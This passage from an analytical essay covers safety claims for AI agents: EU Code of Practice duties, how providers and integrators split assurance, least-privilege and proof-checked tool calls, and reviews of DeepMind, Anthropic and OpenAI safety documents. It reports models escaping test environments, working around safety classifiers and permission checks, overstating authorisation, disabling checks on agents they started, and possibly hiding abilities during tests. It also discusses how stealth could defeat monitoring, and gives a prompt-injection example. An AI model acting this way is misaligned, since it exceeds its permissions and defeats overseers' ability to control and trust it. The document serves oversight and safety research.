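The provider should finish the update within a reasonable time after it learns of the problem. If it is changing the model itself, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It also has to update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities, tendencies and access have not changed.

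An ordinary assume-guarantee contract does not require the provider to act when a deployment breaks an assumption. The Code may require the provider to reassess its model when integrators do this, even if no harm has followed. A provider can still assume that agents will have no internet access, but it must drop that assumption once it learns that many of them have it.

If a signatory finds a model's systemic risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 also allows it to restrict the release, for example through licence terms or usage restrictions, and then reassess the risk. The signatory must include a safety margin that accounts for people bypassing or disabling its safeguards. If its decision depends on particular safeguards, it must also test how well they work. On a natural reading, a provider that relies on approval steps must account for integrators who remove them.

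The Code is less helpful to integrators than the safety manual in IEC 61508, which the manufacturer writes for the engineer who will install the part. The full Model Report goes to the AI Office, and Measure 10.2 requires a public summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Even then, the provider may remove sensitive commercial information. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a separate duty on agent builders to obtain the provider's technical documentation and take the model's known limitations into account. Still, the chapter does not guarantee that a company building a coding agent will read the conditions that the AI Office has read.

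### Whom the Code binds

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission lists 21 signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A provider that hasn't signed must still comply with the AI Act, but it can show compliance in another way.

Many signatories have no duties under this chapter, since it covers only models with systemic risk. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting write that they assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The drafters warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might pass this threshold within a few years, and asked the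 Commission to limit the duties to the most advanced ones.

The Code's restriction to systemic risks also limits how far it supports the general view. A refund agent that pays the wrong customer isn't a systemic risk, so the Code does not require its provider to test for wrong refunds, however much authority the agent has. Someone who wants providers to cover such ordinary losses can borrow the Code's method but cannot cite the Code as an existing requirement.

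### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena (2026) in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

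The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, which could give it evidence about how integrators use those models.

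The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in the summer of 2026, when their models escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, quotes the Commission's Henna Virkkunen saying the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". Stanciuc (2026) wrote on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

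These cases may not clarify what providers must expect of integrators. Both incidents happened during the companies' own tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act's research exemption covers them. A case about a customer's agent would clarify more, because the AI Office would have to decide whether the provider should have foreseen the agent's tools and permissions.

Until then, the provider makes the first judgement about what is foreseeable. Martino Lena argues that companies still partly define what counts as safe by their own criteria, and that nobody holds them to account for choices such as when to stop testing. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting wrote that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI, and they recommended a dedicated foresight unit. Without one, the office will find it hard to contradict a provider who says it did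 not foresee a new kind of agent.

### The reply that such claims would be too costly or too weak

Critics say that covering every expected deployment would take too much work. If each of the five kinds of limit has just three settings, such as no memory, memory for one task and permanent memory, there are 3^5 = 243 combinations. Testing each for the Code's four mandatory risks would take 972 evaluations. The Code suggests at least 20 working days to design, run and analyse most evaluations, so one team would need about 75 years at that rate. This overstates the time, because a team can reuse a test in a new configuration much faster than it can design one. But no provider could test all the combinations of real tools and data.

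Testing at the widest expected authority is supposed to avoid this. If an agent with every tool and no approval requirements cannot do serious harm, an agent with fewer tools presumably can't either. This is plausible for what a model can do, since an agent can ignore tools it doesn't need, but less plausible for how it tends to behave. An agent that lacks a tool it needs may look for a way around its limits when it would otherwise have just finished the task. A model's performance also varies with its harness, so a test that grants every permission but uses a poor harness could miss the greatest danger. A provider would have to test several broad configurations, and test again as integrators invent new ones.

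The Code limits this burden somewhat. Signatories need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate, and they can skip some work for a model that is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed. Small companies may report in less detail.

A claim that covers wide authority may also be too weak to be useful. In the refund example, the provider could claim fewer than one wrong refund in 10,000 conversations for agents within its limits. Suppose the claim must also cover shops that allow permanent memory and open web access, where the rate is 1 in 500 (again an invented figure). A careful shop with 1,000 conversations a day would then have to plan for two wrong refunds a day instead of one every ten days. If the provider published only this claim, it would not reflect the shop's tighter limits, and the shop would have less reason to keep them.

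Some uses are also impossible to foresee. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) makes this point about the many products that companies build on general-purpose models. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), nobody in the supply chain has a complete picture of the system.

Gardhouse and colleagues think providers should handle some risks in the model, but they agree that providers cannot fully anticipate the risks of a particular combination of tools and surroundings. They describe an agent that Anthropic set up to run a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. This is a single case and the losses were small, but it shows how much results can change when an agent deals with different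 people.

Supporters can accept much of this. They ask a provider to cover only the uses it should expect, so an unforeseeable use does not count against it. They can also let it publish more than one claim, using the compulsory and optional assumptions described by Šljivo and colleagues. A provider could choose compulsory assumptions that every expected deployment meets and make its optional ones as strict as it likes. The careful shop would get its figure of 1 in 10,000, and the others would still have 1 in 500.

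This answers the objection about weak claims better than the one about cost, because the provider now has to gather evidence for both. For ordinary commercial losses, the extra tests may not be worth the money, since a shop can buy insurance or accept a few bad refunds. The tests are easier to justify for cyberattacks and other severe harms, whose victims haven't agreed to anything and may never have heard of the integrator.

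The two views differ most when a provider cannot show that its model is safe with the authority it expects integrators to grant. If stating limits is enough, the provider may still sell the coding model with a manual that rules out open internet access. Under the Code, a provider that finds the resulting systemic risk unacceptable must first restrict the release or add safeguards to reduce the risk. If neither works, it must not release the model.

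## Two views that do without limits stated by the provider

Stated limits cause trouble because the provider makes the safety claim but the integrator, a different company, controls whether its conditions hold. One way to avoid this is for the integrator to make the whole claim itself, since it chooses the agent's authority. Another is for the provider to make a claim that holds whatever authority the agent has, so that the integrator has no condition to break.

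### Leaving the claim to the integrator

Some people want the integrator to make the safety claim. Because a model can act only through the tools it is given, they conclude that a safety case has to cover the assembled agent. Their view goes further than railway practice, where a supplier's claim is one input to the assessment of the whole system. Under their approach, the integrator assumes the model might attempt anything and bases its case on what the rest of the system allows.

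The main principle behind such a case is least privilege, which computer security has used since the 1970s. An agent should have only the permissions its current task needs, and these should change with the task. For example, a refund agent handling one customer's complaint can read that customer's order and request one refund. It loses both permissions when the conversation ends.

For agents, several companies share this work. The agent's developer should tie permissions to the task rather than the agent's lasting identity, check each tool call before it runs, and limit how often the agent can call its tools. The company that deploys the agent should adapt those permissions to its own business, decide which further actions need fresh authorisation, and avoid running the agent with wide access to the host computer. The cloud platform should supply an isolated environment with restricted file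 and network access. The model's provider has no separate task here unless it also sells the finished agent, in which case it should enforce the isolation itself.

This puts the decisions with the companies that control the settings, but a company still has to rely on others. A shop that buys a refund agent has to assume that the developer's checks work and that the cloud platform's isolation holds. These assumptions about software replace an assumption about the model, and they are usually easier to test.

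### Permissions that combine across agents

Least privilege also has a gap when several agents work together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the power to approve someone else's access. Agents with modest permissions can also do a great deal together by passing work to one another.

Parisel proposes to look for such combinations before deployment. The method arranges a company's resources in a tree, with departments as branches, and measures the distance between two resources as

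> d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, and F is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. Two resources in different departments have only the root of the tree in common, so D is 0 and the distance is between 0.5 and 1. Two resources in the same department have D of at least 1 and a distance of at most 0.25.

Suppose a refund agent writes notes on orders, and a finance agent reads those notes along with the company's bank records. The refund agent can then influence the finance agent through the notes. The greatest distance between anything the refund agent writes and anything the finance agent reads is at least 0.5, because the bank records belong to another department. If the company's alarm threshold is 0.4, the method draws an arrow from the refund agent to the finance agent and counts the finance agent's payments among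 the refund agent's possible effects. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately would not reveal this connection.

The result is a warning and does not show that one agent can steer the other. Parisel offers a theory but no trial in a real company, and a company using the theory has to choose the threshold. Still, it gives integrators a reason to make their case for all their connected agents together.

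### Requiring a proof before each action

The simplest way to enforce least privilege is to check every tool call against fixed rules. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a system that does this, with rules such as a maximum payment and a list of permitted websites. In a public contest with a $5,000 prize, attackers manipulated the model in 74.6% of attempts under permissive rules and in none of 879 attempts under restrictive ones. Uchibeke works for the company behind the system, and both the rules and the attackers differed between the two conditions, so the result supports strict rules more than this product. The system doesn't prevent harm from actions that the rules permit.

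That last gap is hard to close with rules, because whoever writes them must foresee every situation in which a permitted action could do damage. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the most formal version of integrator-side assurance, which puts this burden on the agent. The people who set up the agent write down what must stay true. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call will keep it true. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if it is valid.

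Their main example is a travel agency's agent that arranges a three-night trip for a family. Its contract has three clauses: spending commitments stay within 2,000 euros including fees, the passport goes only to the consulate, and every hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Let C stand for all three together. Each tool comes with a model, which is a description of every state that a call might lead to, including states partway through. To make a call, the agent must prove:

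> For every state that fits what the agent can see and satisfies C, the tool's model allows at least one outcome, and every outcome it allows satisfies C.

Suppose the agent has already committed 900 euros and tries to book a hotel for up to 1,200. The model allows a total of 2,100 euros, so the statement is false and no valid proof exists. A booking of up to 1,100 euros would pass. The contract needs no separate limit on each payment, and the agent can divide the budget in any way. Without the requirement of at least one outcome, "every outcome satisfies C" would be automatically true of a model that described no outcomes for some call, just as any model satisfies an assume-guarantee contract whose assumption no deployment can meet.

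In a sample session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, and the Airlock rejects the call because the hotel has no rating. The agent then asks for a rating twice, gets a 5 both times and tries another hotel. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to a stranger's address, and the Airlock rejects that call too. In both cases, it finds only that the call lacks a valid proof. It doesn't detect the agency's conflict of interest or the prompt injection.

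### Why the result holds for any model

Ciliberto and colleagues prove by induction over the agent's actions that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes.

1. The Airlock starts the contract only in a state that satisfies C.
2. If C holds before a call, the accepted proof shows that it holds throughout the call and when the call ends.
3. Between calls, the Airlock runs a control routine of its own, which somebody has proved in advance to preserve C. If waiting any longer could break a clause, the routine ends the contract.
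4. Each action therefore begins in a state that satisfies C, and step 2 or 3 applies again.

Prices change and emails arrive while the agent is looking for a proof, so the proof must also cover the changes that could happen during a set number of control steps. If the agent takes longer, its request expires.

None of these steps depends on how the agent chose its action or found its proof. A careless agent, an agent influenced by an attacker and an agent that tries to cheat all face the same check. The worst any of them can do, as far as the clauses are concerned, is fail at the task. An integrator could replace the model with a more capable one without repeating the safety argument. The fictional robotics company described by Barrett and colleagues, by contrast, has to validate its coding agent again whenever the model changes. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorems.

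### What the proof assumes about tools and outside services

The guarantee is still conditional. Ciliberto and colleagues list seven conditions, none of which concerns the model's abilities or intentions. The failures in the table are illustrations based on the family's trip.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets through a "proof" that 2,100 is less than 2,000 |
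| Each tool's model covers everything the tool can do | The booking tool also buys travel insurance, which its model leaves out |
| The contract starts in a safe state, and the control routine preserves it | The routine waits too long and misses the 30-day deadline |
| The Airlock follows its specified procedure | Someone changes the recipient after the Airlock has checked the proof |
| The records match the world | The hotel charges more than the recorded maximum |
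| The clauses express what the family wants | The three nights are in three different cities, which no clause forbids |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent finds an open network connection and writes to the hotel directly |

Engineers can test or prove some of these assumptions, such as those about the checker and the order of the Airlock's steps. Others depend on companies that the integrator doesn't control. For example, a payment service has to respect the spending cap in each instruction, and a hotel has to keep the rooms it has confirmed. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record who answers for each assumption and what happens if it fails. They add that a promise to pay for a failure is no evidence that the failure won't occur.

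The design also still depends on AI models in two ways. First, a formula can't determine whether a hotel suits a family, so the contract names an "expert", which may be a language model with a fixed prompt, and treats its rating as correct. A hotel could write its description to get a high rating. Second, if the agent's model runs on its provider's servers, the provider receives whatever the agent reads, even though the Airlock checks every tool call. A family that wants to keep its emails from that provider has to run the model somewhere else.

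It is not yet clear how useful the method is in practice. Somebody has to write the contract in a formal language, and the agent has to find each proof before its request expires. Ciliberto and colleagues leave measuring both to future work, and warn that a fair test must count completed tasks, since a system that rejects every call would have a perfect safety record. Current models are good at finding formal proofs, so writing the contract may be harder. The work covers only one agent under one contract, so it doesn't yet deal with the combinations that worry Parisel.

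For an integrator, the approach is useful against harms that a clause can describe, such as overspending or sending a document to the wrong person. It is much less useful against bad advice to customers, because nobody has a formal definition of bad advice.

### What integrators do not know about the model

Most integrators will rely on checks that sometimes fail, such as filters and human reviewers. They then need to know how often the model will put those checks to the test. Let *p* be the probability that a refund agent proposes a wrong refund in a conversation, and *m* the probability that the shop's checks miss it. The probability of a wrong payment is

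> *p* × *m*

If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and the checks miss one wrong refund in 20, the shop makes a wrong payment once in 20,000 conversations. If *p* is really 1 in 50, it makes one in every 1,000. (These figures are invented.) The shop can measure *m* by giving its own staff wrong refunds to check. It can also estimate *p* from its own tests, but rare failures take tens of thousands of conversations to measure, and the shop can't inspect the model to find out what triggers them. The two probabilities may also be linked, since a model that writes persuasive explanations for its wrong refunds makes them harder to catch.

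An integrator can avoid estimating *p* by assuming that the model will try to cause harm whenever it can. Barrett and colleagues did this for their robotics company, whose coding agent would write software for robots that work beside people. Four people developed the case over 12 weeks, playing the parts of safety experts and decision-makers. They set a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability that the agent would cause unacceptable harm over three months, and counted any death or a loss above $10 million as unacceptable. They allotted half of this limit to human malice, a quarter to the agent's mistakes, and a quarter (1 in 40,000) to scheming by the agent.

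The team imagined an adversary that writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, knows the whole review process, and can spread a harmful change over many small, innocent-looking edits. To defend against it, they planned to block any code that doesn't trace back to an approved request, run several different checking tools, and search the agent's edits for harmful combinations. Two people would review each safety-relevant change without first seeing the agent's explanation. The robots would also have physical limits that no software could override.

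The team could not show that this was enough. The evidence for the new controls did not exist yet, and they knew of no established practice for judging the search across edits. They also noticed that the agent might help write the checking tools, which could then miss the same faults as the agent. In the end they changed the decision, and the case supported spending more money on controls and evidence but not deploying the agent.

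A short exercise with an invented company can't show that such a case is impossible, but it does suggest how much work the worst-case assumption creates, even for a company with safety engineers. Imagining the adversary also means guessing at the model's abilities, which the provider is better placed to do. Barrett and colleagues call it a major structural problem that developers leave this work to each of the many companies that build on their models. They propose component safety cases to relieve those companies of part of it.

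### Claims that hold under any authority

British government guidance on insider threats, which Barrett and colleagues compare with their own case, names capability, opportunity and motivation as the three preconditions for harmful behaviour. An integrator that restricts an agent's tools removes opportunity. A provider that makes a safety claim without stating limits must show that its model lacks either the capability or the motivation.

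Safety researchers call an argument from lack of capability an inability case. It says that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried, whatever tools it had. An argument from lack of motivation is an alignment case, which says that the model could cause the harm but reliably won't. In the notation of contracts, the assumption A is then true of every deployment, and the claim becomes

> for every deployment E: M running in E satisfies G.

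Such a claim would serve every integrator. A shop could add memory or remove an approval step without checking any conditions or losing the provider's assurance. The claim would also protect people from integrators who don't read the manual. Because it would cover even authority the provider can't foresee, it would meet the demand that a provider cover all the authority it can.

DeepMind's published inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro does not go this far. Barrett and colleagues consider it partly misnamed because it relies on oversight inside DeepMind, which customers don't get with the model. They also wrote in August 2026 that they knew of no case claiming that a model is safe in every deployment because it is aligned.

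### Why inability claims expire

Inability cases suit only harms that take unusual skill. Any model that can operate a payment tool can pay the wrong customer, so no provider can claim inability for ordinary mistakes. For harms such as covert sabotage, the claim can stop being true with the next generation of models. Barrett and colleagues expect this to happen with the most capable systems. They point to a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which the agents acted stealthily and showed awareness of their situation.

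An inability claim about a released model may stop being true even if the model's weights don't change, because its abilities also depend on the harness, and integrators keep building better ones. Barrett and colleagues list this among the serious objections to the inability part of their case, since tools, memory and accumulated context might let the agent act stealthily when the tested model could not. Another objection is that a model could hide its abilities when it recognises a test. They concluded that a future version of the case should drop the inability argument and rely on controls.

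Expiry creates a problem for integrators. Suppose a company gives a coding agent wide authority because the provider has shown that the model cannot carry out covert sabotage. Two years later, the provider retires that model and replaces it with one that can. The company then needs controls it never had a reason to build, and its staff now depend on the agent.

An alignment case would not expire in this way, because it doesn't depend on the model's weakness. But evidence for it is hard to find. The claim covers all deployments, including those with tools that don't exist yet, and tests sample only a limited number. A model might behave well in every test and badly in a situation that no tester thought of. Observing good behavior is therefore not enough, and a provider would also need to show why the model behaves well and why the same cause will operate elsewhere.

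Even a successful alignment case would not cover every harm, because an agent with good aims can still believe a forged receipt or misread an order. The robotics company assigned separate shares of its risk to mistakes and scheming, and an alignment case would help only with scheming. To also cover mistakes, the provider would have to show that its model is reliable at every task under any authority. The integrators who grant the widest authority would depend most on that claim.

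## What published safety claims assume, and whether an integrator can use them

The main claim of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is that the model could not cause severe harm in the deployment concerned, even if it were misaligned. The first step in the argument for this claim relies on oversight by the company running the model.

### The argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot scheme

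*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes an argument that depends on two abilities, stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as who is watching it, and its ability to use that knowledge.

1. People subject to "default oversight", the ordinary checks that a company makes on its employees, cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at avoiding detection.
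2. A misaligned model under comparable oversight would therefore need as much stealth as the most skilled people. It would also need at least basic situational awareness.
3. Tests on substitute tasks indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
4. The model therefore cannot cause severe harm.

Because the model would need both abilities, step 3 holds if either is missing, which gives the argument some protection against a mistaken test result. However, Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind tested both abilities by the same method, so a model that hid its abilities could mislead DeepMind about both. They also note that the human results used for comparison are noisy, and that the comparison reverses on two of the five stealth tasks.

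Step 1 makes the claim conditional on default oversight. If nobody reviews the changes a coding agent makes to a company's live servers, the agent could do harm openly. A test showing that it lacks stealth would then be little evidence that the company is safe. In contract notation, default oversight belongs in the assumption A.

### Whether ordinary oversight prevents severe harm

DeepMind describes its support for the first step as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. They consider this an intuitive analogy and offer two counterexamples.

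In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In both incidents, one change passed through ordinary controls without any stealth and reached a system where it could do enormous damage.

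The CrowdStrike example is stronger than Knight Capital, whose loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. The reviewers set that threshold themselves because DeepMind's paper doesn't define severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, and a saboteur might not be able to cause such a failure at will. Still, one good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that people under default oversight *cannot* cause severe harm. DeepMind could instead claim that they rarely do, but it would then have to estimate how rarely, and its conclusion would be a probability.

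For an integrator, the two incidents mainly show why permissions matter. An agent that can send an update to millions of computers needs stricter checks than one that can only propose it, however stealthy either agent is. The reviewers add that people are a poor model for AI agents, which work faster, produce more than anyone can read, and can all make the same mistake at once.

### The missing description of the system

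An integrator also has to know whether its own agent resembles the one in the safety case. DeepMind's paper does not define "AI model" or "internal deployment", nor does it specify the agent's access to the internet, internal systems or code, or how independently the agent would work. It is also unclear about how many copies would be in use and what effect a model update would have.

The scope of "internal deployment" affects how much harm is possible. If staff throughout Google use the model, it may contribute code to Android and Chrome, which have about 3.8 billion users each. If only some DeepMind researchers use it, most of those routes to harm are unavailable or at least much less direct.

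To continue their work, the reviewers drew up their own description of a realistic deployment. It has 11 components:

- the people who assign tasks and those who review the results
- the harness, the software that assembles the model's prompts, and the memory
- the language model
- access rules, safety monitors, logs and incident response
- the gateway through which the agent uses its tools.

DeepMind tested only the language model, but an agent's other components could add to its abilities. For example, an agent might gradually learn from prompts and stored notes how its company monitors it. A harness that lets it take many small steps might help it avoid detection, because each file read or settings change looks harmless by itself. The reviewers inferred this possibility but did not demonstrate it in an experiment. They judged that DeepMind's results moderately support the claim that the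 model lacks top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly support the same claim about real deployments.

DeepMind made its tests public, so an integrator could repeat them on its own agent, with its own tools and memory. This would remove some of the uncertainty about the harness, but it would not show that the tasks are realistic or that the agent performed as well as it could.

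The review has limits too. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months and had little contact with DeepMind, which may have an unpublished description of the system. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. They praised the safety case as unusually explicit compared with what other developers publish, and this explicitness allowed them to find the gaps.

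DeepMind also limits the claim in time, extending it to the model's "immediate successors" within four months. A company would have been too late to rely on it in 2026, even if its deployment had matched Google's exactly.

### RobotCorp's attempt to use the claim

RobotCorp, a fictional robotics company invented by Barrett and colleagues, tried to use the safety case anyway. It already had an adequate safety case for code written by people, so when its chief executive wanted to introduce Gemini 2.5, the safety team had to consider only the new risks. The team hoped to use DeepMind's argument about scheming as a ready-made component.

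This failed for three reasons:

- DeepMind made its claim about deployment inside Google, with oversight that a customer doesn't get with the model.
- The claim covers only severe harm. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million, a hundredth of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. A fault that cost $200 million would be consistent with DeepMind's claim and 20 times RobotCorp's limit.
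- The argument had unresolved objections, some of which DeepMind had raised itself. Barrett and colleagues list 18 objections to RobotCorp's own draft case, and 11 of them concern the part inherited from DeepMind.

Stephen Barrett led both the external review and the trial, so the trial's third reason is not an independent finding. The first two reasons don't depend on anyone's opinion of DeepMind's tests. Even a flawless argument about severe harm inside Google would not have given RobotCorp the claim it needed.

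### How RobotCorp changed its decision and its system

The team first narrowed its plan from letting the whole company use Gemini 2.5 to providing a coding agent for product developers. It also dropped the inherited assumption that an agent under oversight is comparable to an employee under oversight, and planned specific controls to replace it. It did not resolve one serious objection, that an agent might act faster than anyone could respond, whether or not it hid what it was doing.

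The team then widened the system it was trying to make safe. It now included the agent's harness and permissions, the process for developing and checking software, and the robots themselves, which would need to withstand harmful code that got through. It excluded the internet and Gemini 2.5 as Google supplies it. RobotCorp was making a claim about its own configured agent, and treated the model as a dependency it could not vouch for.

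These changes made a safety case conceivable, but the team had no evidence for the new controls, so it could support spending more on them but not deployment. It also did not compare that spending with the savings from faster programming, so the decision to spend more was only partly justified.

A comparison with the British guidance on insider threats also revealed risks that neither DeepMind's argument nor RobotCorp's had covered. An agent might influence the people who work with it, teach a malicious employee new skills, or fetch data for someone who has no right to it. RobotCorp had to discover these risks itself, which is the kind of work that component safety cases are meant to reduce.

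### Anthropic's claims about internal and external usage

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic enforces this limit on who may use the model, so a company that builds on Fable does not have to show that the limit is met.

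The argument about the model's own goals is spread over several documents. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the provider still rates misalignment risk "low" in its new system card, the report on abilities and safety tests published with a new model. Mowshowitz describes the section on that risk as a "delta", meaning an update to an earlier assessment, so an integrator has to look up the earlier documents to find what the rating depends on.

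Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses internal and external usage separately. It concludes that catastrophic harm from internal usage is "likely to be mitigated", and that such harm from external usage is "unlikely compared with internal usage, and somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic thus expects fewer dangerous situations among its customers but is less confident that they would be mitigated if they arose.

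Suppose, using invented figures, that dangerous behaviour is ten times rarer in external usage, and that controls stop 90% of cases inside Anthropic but 60% outside. If the internal rate of dangerous behaviour is set to 1, the risk is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for external usage and 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 for internal usage. But a customer might give its agent the same access as Anthropic's own staff do, and dangerous behaviour might then be as common as it is internally. That customer's risk would be 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, four times the internal figure. An integrator that plans to grant wide authority should find out why Anthropic expects less danger outside the company before relying on that comparison.

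The same report devotes about six pages to reversible threats from internal usage and about one to those from external usage, understandably, since Anthropic knows its own systems best. An appendix describes the internal protections, including sandboxes, classifiers that block actions, review of code changes, and after-the-fact monitoring. A company that runs its own agent has to decide which of these to build.

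Anthropic's earlier *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, lists "deployment and usage patterns" among the background expectations in its evidence. Unlike a stated limit, an expectation can turn out to be wrong without any customer breaking a rule. Relying on expectations is closer to the view that a provider should cover the authority it can expect integrators to grant, provided that the provider revises its expectations when customers change what they do.

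### Test results that an integrator can use

System cards also contain evidence about how a model behaves under particular limits. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that, while monitoring internal use, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks. Sometimes the model overstated what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a separate goal.

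An integrator can turn this rate into a rough upper estimate for its own agent. If an agent produces 200 outputs in a run and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a workaround, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.9999^200, or about 2%, so a tiny rate per output can matter in a run with many outputs. The calculation assumes that cases are spread evenly, that monitoring catches them all, and that the integrator's tasks resemble those of Anthropic's staff. The last assumption is doubtful for a refund agent.

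Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. A customer who tells a refund agent that "the manager has already approved this" is making such a claim, so the shop should have its payment software check for the approval. But the model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints, which somewhat helps integrators who can control it only through instructions.

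Some results are specific to one product. When Anthropic tested the model on its own website, claude.ai, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so an integrator that writes its own system prompt can't assume the same improvement. Anthropic tests resistance to prompt injection separately for coding, computer use and browser use, so an integrator can look for the setting most like its own.

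Tools can also distort a test of a model's capabilities. Mowshowitz quotes the 5.2 card on an exercise where teams used Mythos 5.2 for difficult scientific research. The teams had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes partly to specific products and tools and not necessarily to the model. Better tools might have produced better research, so the result is a poor guide to the most the model could do in a purpose-built harness.

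### OpenAI's ratings and tests

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both are available in its own products and through an API, so other companies can build agents on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses dangerous capabilities and has separate chapters on internal deployment, safeguards and threat modelling.

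The card's ratings are useful for worst-case planning. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both models are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, and that only Astra is rated High for AI self-improvement. An integrator that designs its controls against a misbehaving agent should therefore assume that the agent is very good at breaking into computers. This applies even if the integrator chooses Sol for a simple task, such as handling a shop's refunds, that may need almost none of that skill.

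A rating of this kind describes what a model can do, but an integrator must still work out which permissions are safe. Other tests provide evidence about whether a model respects permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September for an earlier model, includes tests on obeying restrictions. They cover automatic review, warnings, and a "honeypot", a planted opportunity that the model should decline to exploit. Other tests cover unintended communication between agents, which is relevant to limits on network access.

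OpenAI also forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent. This is a sensible way to test a model under realistic conditions, but it reflects how OpenAI's own programmers work. A bank whose agents handle loan applications would have to run a similar simulation on its own records.

### Conditions, expectations and evidence in provider documents

The table sorts the main statements by the part they play in a safety claim.

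| Source | Statement about deployment | Limit it concerns | Part it plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case, per *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* | People under default oversight cannot cause severe harm | Approval steps and other oversight | Condition of the claim, with the oversight not specified |
| The same safety case | The claim concerns an "AI model" in "internal deployment" | Tools, network access and memory | Condition whose meaning the reviewers could not determine |
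| Anthropic, April 2026 | Deployment and usage patterns | The deployment as a whole | Background expectation |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Catastrophic harm is less likely from external than from internal usage | The deployment as a whole | Part of the claim |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | The model worked around safeguards or permission checks in under 0.01% of monitored outputs | Tool permissions | Evidence from internal use |
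| Anthropic, November 2026 | Organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2 | Who may use the model | Restriction that the provider enforces |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Tests on respecting automatic review and warnings | Tool permissions and approval steps | Evidence about behaviour |

An integrator has to use each kind of assumption differently. If a claim depends on a condition, the integrator must meet that condition before relying on the claim, which it can't do if nobody can tell what the condition requires. It can apply a test result only as far as its own agent resembles the one tested. If a provider's argument relies on an expectation about customers, an unusual customer should check whether the argument still applies to it. Advice, such as Anthropic's on choosing tools and data, has less force than any of these. Public documents may not give the fullest account of a provider's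 assumptions, since signatories of the EU's Code explain theirs to the AI Office.

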